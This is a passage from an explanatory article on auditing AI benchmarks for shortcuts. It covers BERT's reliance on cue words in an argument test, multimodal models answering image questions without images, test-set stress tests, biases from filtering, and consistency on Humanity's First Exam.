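In the test set, "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants in 77% of items, and that warrant was the right one in only 52% of those. The same rule would score 51.5% there, so "not" alone can't explain BERT's result. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are" and word pairs such as "will not". On the items that were easy for BERT, it relied less on "not" than two simpler models did, which suggests it had learned when to use other cues.

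To repair the test, they added a second copy of each item with the opposite claim. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each pair of warrants now appears twice, with a different correct answer each time. A rule that uses only the warrants makes the same choice both times and is right once, so it scores 50% whichever words it relies on. The same is true of a rule that also uses the reason, because both copies have the same reason.

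Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the original data and tested it on the rebalanced items, where its best run scored 53.3% and its average was 50.4%. This result is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the partial-input scores. Niven and Kao account for the full 77% by adding the gains from the reason and the claim to the score for warrants alone, but those gains come from the best of 20 runs and don't appear in the medians.

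The result shows that BERT learned cues from the original data. It doesn't show that a language model can't learn to follow arguments, because BERT had only 1,210 training examples and training on them did little to favor learning anything else. Rebalancing didn't remove every cue either. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on items with opposite claims, it scored above chance by using patterns that linked claims with warrants. An auditor therefore has to repeat the partial-input tests after a repair.

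The same kind of fix works outside language. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* is about models that predict whether biological entities, such as a drug and a protein, are associated. Some entities appear mostly in positive examples, so a model can predict the answer from one entity without using the other. The paper proposes a test that balances how often each entity appears in positive and negative examples.

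### Image questions answered without the image

Benchmarks for models that process both text and images have a similar weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and gave the questions alone to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

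These percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions with the images and 50% without them. It has kept 71% of its accuracy, but random guessing alone would keep 36%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a fairer figure:

(50 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 56%

Even so, chance can't explain a benchmark on which models keep almost all their accuracy without images.

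Some of this success comes from sources other than flaws in the wording. A medical question may include the patient's history, which a doctor would use too, and some diagnoses are more common than others. Models may also have seen the questions during training. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning the dataset's name raised accuracy significantly, which fits this explanation. But all these sources inflate the score on a benchmark that is supposed to measure visual understanding.

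Accuracy also depended on the prompt, and it fell when the researchers told the models that the image was missing and asked them to guess. Without this warning, the models often described an image that did not exist and based their answers on it. An auditor who only asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how many items a model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, after removing every image. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists is uneven because the model had trained on thousands of questions from the same source. But the result shows that the benchmark's text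 contains enough patterns for a model to outscore radiologists without seeing any X-rays.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A medical model that read only the questions scored 55.3%, beating two of the multimodal systems. That score is not far above chance, so it is more a sign that those two systems are weak than that the textual cues are strong. One of the two answered "yes" whatever the image showed. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

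Benchmark designers have begun to include such checks. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced every image in its medical benchmark with a blank one, and accuracy fell by roughly 25% for all five models tested. The images matter, but much of the accuracy does not depend on them. The score for reasoning quality fell further, by 30% to 51%. Asadi and colleagues found that reasoning about imaginary images looked no different from reasoning about real ones. The two findings are compatible because *OpenMedReason* grades the reasoning against a checklist for each case, while a reader who sees only the reasoning has nothing to check it against.

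### Multiple-choice answers without the question

An auditor can also remove the question and keep the answer options. This can reveal a shortcut when the right option differs from the wrong ones, for example in its wording. BERT's score from the warrants alone comes from this kind of test.

*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) introduces a Polish benchmark for models that process text and images. It includes two controls, one without the image and one without the question, because a 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues found that language models achieved considerable accuracy from the answer options alone. In the control without the question, the model gets the image and the answer options. For yes-or-no items, it gets the image and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no", so a good score on these items would suggest that one answer is too common or that the answer can be guessed from the image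 alone.

### Training a model on the test set

Removing the image shows which questions a model can already answer without it. It does not show how many more it could answer after learning the benchmark's own patterns. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to measure this before a benchmark is released. Their Test-set Stress-Test has four steps:

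1. Remove the images or videos and divide the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Have it answer the fifth part, and record a score for each question. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the right option.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth once.

Every question then has a score from a model that never trained on it. A model can probably answer the high-scoring questions without looking. The average score estimates how much of the benchmark can be answered this way. Comparing it with the same model's score before training separates the part due to general knowledge from the part due to patterns in the test. The table gives the results for Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

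| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

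The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one. The size of a dishwasher hardly varies, so a model can estimate it from the word alone.

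GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but training on the test set did not help Qwen2-7B. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer these questions mostly from general knowledge. Rebalancing the answers would do little to prevent this, so a designer would have to write questions that models can't answer from general knowledge alone.

A model can learn a test set's patterns from training data produced from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions that were made from VSI-Bench's templates but were about other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without them, from 25.9 to 44.7. A developer who saw only the first gain could easily mistake it for a large improvement in spatial understanding.

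They then removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, using rules written by hand for each type of question. The trained model's score without video dropped from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the widening came from the choice of questions. An automatic procedure, which removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7.

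The method assumes that the designer knows which part of an item should matter, that any cue lies in the rest of the item, and that the cue recurs often enough to be learned from four fifths of the questions. These assumptions may fail, and a stronger model might find more cues, so a small gain is weak evidence that a benchmark has no shortcuts. The test takes only about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one graphics processor, but its results can vary. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repetitions.

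### Cues in the part that was removed

A test without images can't detect cues in the images or cues that depend on the question and image together. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" only when a long question comes with a dark image or a short question with a bright one. Neither the question nor the image predicts the answer alone, so both partial-input baselines would score 50%, but a model that received both could learn the pattern.

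An auditor can check for single cues inside an image by building a detector for each suspected cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this for four collections of chest X-rays used to train COVID-19 models. Each "detective" is a network meant to respond to one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If it can separate positive from negative images, the cue predicts the diagnosis in that collection. Detectives for sharpness and contrast succeeded on COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but no detective succeeded on the other three collections, which medical professionals had curated. The approach works only if someone has thought of the cue and the detective responds to nothing else. A detective that could also recognise disease would raise a false alarm on a dataset without the shortcut.

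### An available shortcut may go unused

A successful partial-input baseline proves that a benchmark contains a shortcut, but not that a particular model uses it. Suppose a baseline correctly answers 60 of 100 image questions from the text alone, and a multimodal model correctly answers 90. The model would get the same score whether it used the image for all 90 or answered 60 from the text and only 30 from the image.

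Finding out what the model does requires an intervention, like the swaps in the drone and X-ray experiments. The study of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays replaced each X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was correct. Four systems changed some of their answers, so they used the image, but they kept about half of the answers that had originally been correct. A system that relied fully on the image would have changed nearly all of them.

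### How filtering can bias a benchmark

Repairing a benchmark by removing every question that some model answers correctly without the image also discards sound questions and biases scores on the rest. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so filtering on a single attempt discards about a quarter of the sound questions. On the questions that remain, that model's recorded score without the image is zero, which is below chance. Similar models will probably score low as well, for reasons unrelated to their ability to interpret images. Filtering with several different models and several attempts each reduces this bias.

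The choice of filter also affects which questions are removed. Brown and colleagues built a second, simpler diagnostic from hand-picked features, and it selected mostly different questions for removal than the language model did. Their hand-written rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. They therefore released the result as a separate benchmark rather than as a replacement for VSI-Bench.

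Keeping only questions that current models get wrong can also select for questions with wrong answers in the key. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve language models on 3,076 medical questions, 107 of which all twelve answered incorrectly. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of those 107 (61%). It made the same judgement about 60 of 445 questions (13%) on which the four best models disagreed. These are a model's judgements, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a "hard" benchmark made from the 107 questions would probably measure errors in the key more than medical knowledge.

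### Replacing a benchmark

A designer who has to write a new out-of-distribution test can use three conditions from Geirhos and colleagues: the test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right solution, and be difficult for most current models. The second condition rules out tests such as classifying random noise, which have no right answer. The third saves effort, but choosing tests because models fail them can also introduce biases.

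No benchmark stays reliable forever. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, was designed to be free of shortcuts. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers looked more closely and found more shortcuts than its designers had expected. The article in The Gradient therefore recommends "rolling" benchmarks, which designers keep revising as models learn to use subtler cues.

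### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions reliably. Models must, for example, count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 items form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

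The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

Random mistakes could account for most or all of this drop, because the model has to answer correctly several times in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and less often if it needs more successes. A model that relied on incidental details of a question would also fail when those details changed, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model used a shortcut.

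Total scores can't show whether a model uses a shortcut, because models with the same totals can make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose one model makes a random mistake on 3% of its answers, while another always fails one particular variant in every eighth family and gets everything else right. Both are right on about 97% of single tries and answer all four questions correctly in about 88% of families. If someone runs the exam again, the first model will fail on different questions and the second on the same ones. Only repeated failures on the same questions would suggest a shortcut, and even then the model might just be unable to make out certain pictures.

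Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that models failed more from perception errors and random slips than from shortcuts. The top five models solved every family at least once, so they did not lack the ability altogether. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Another test with reworded problems also suggests that models' answers are unstable. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K. Median accuracy was 93.8% with the original wording, but 77.8% when a model had to answer every wording of a problem correctly. The original wording did not consistently help or hurt the models, though it should have helped them if they had mainly relied on cues in it. Of the problems the median model missed in the original wording, it solved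 64% in at least one other wording.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions has little bearing on the drop. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. If each model were right 97% of the time, a question would still have a 46% chance of being kept (1 − 0.97²⁰), so the filter did not select only questions with a hidden trap. A more direct check for shortcuts would be to remove the pictures from the visual questions and count how many the models still answer correctly.
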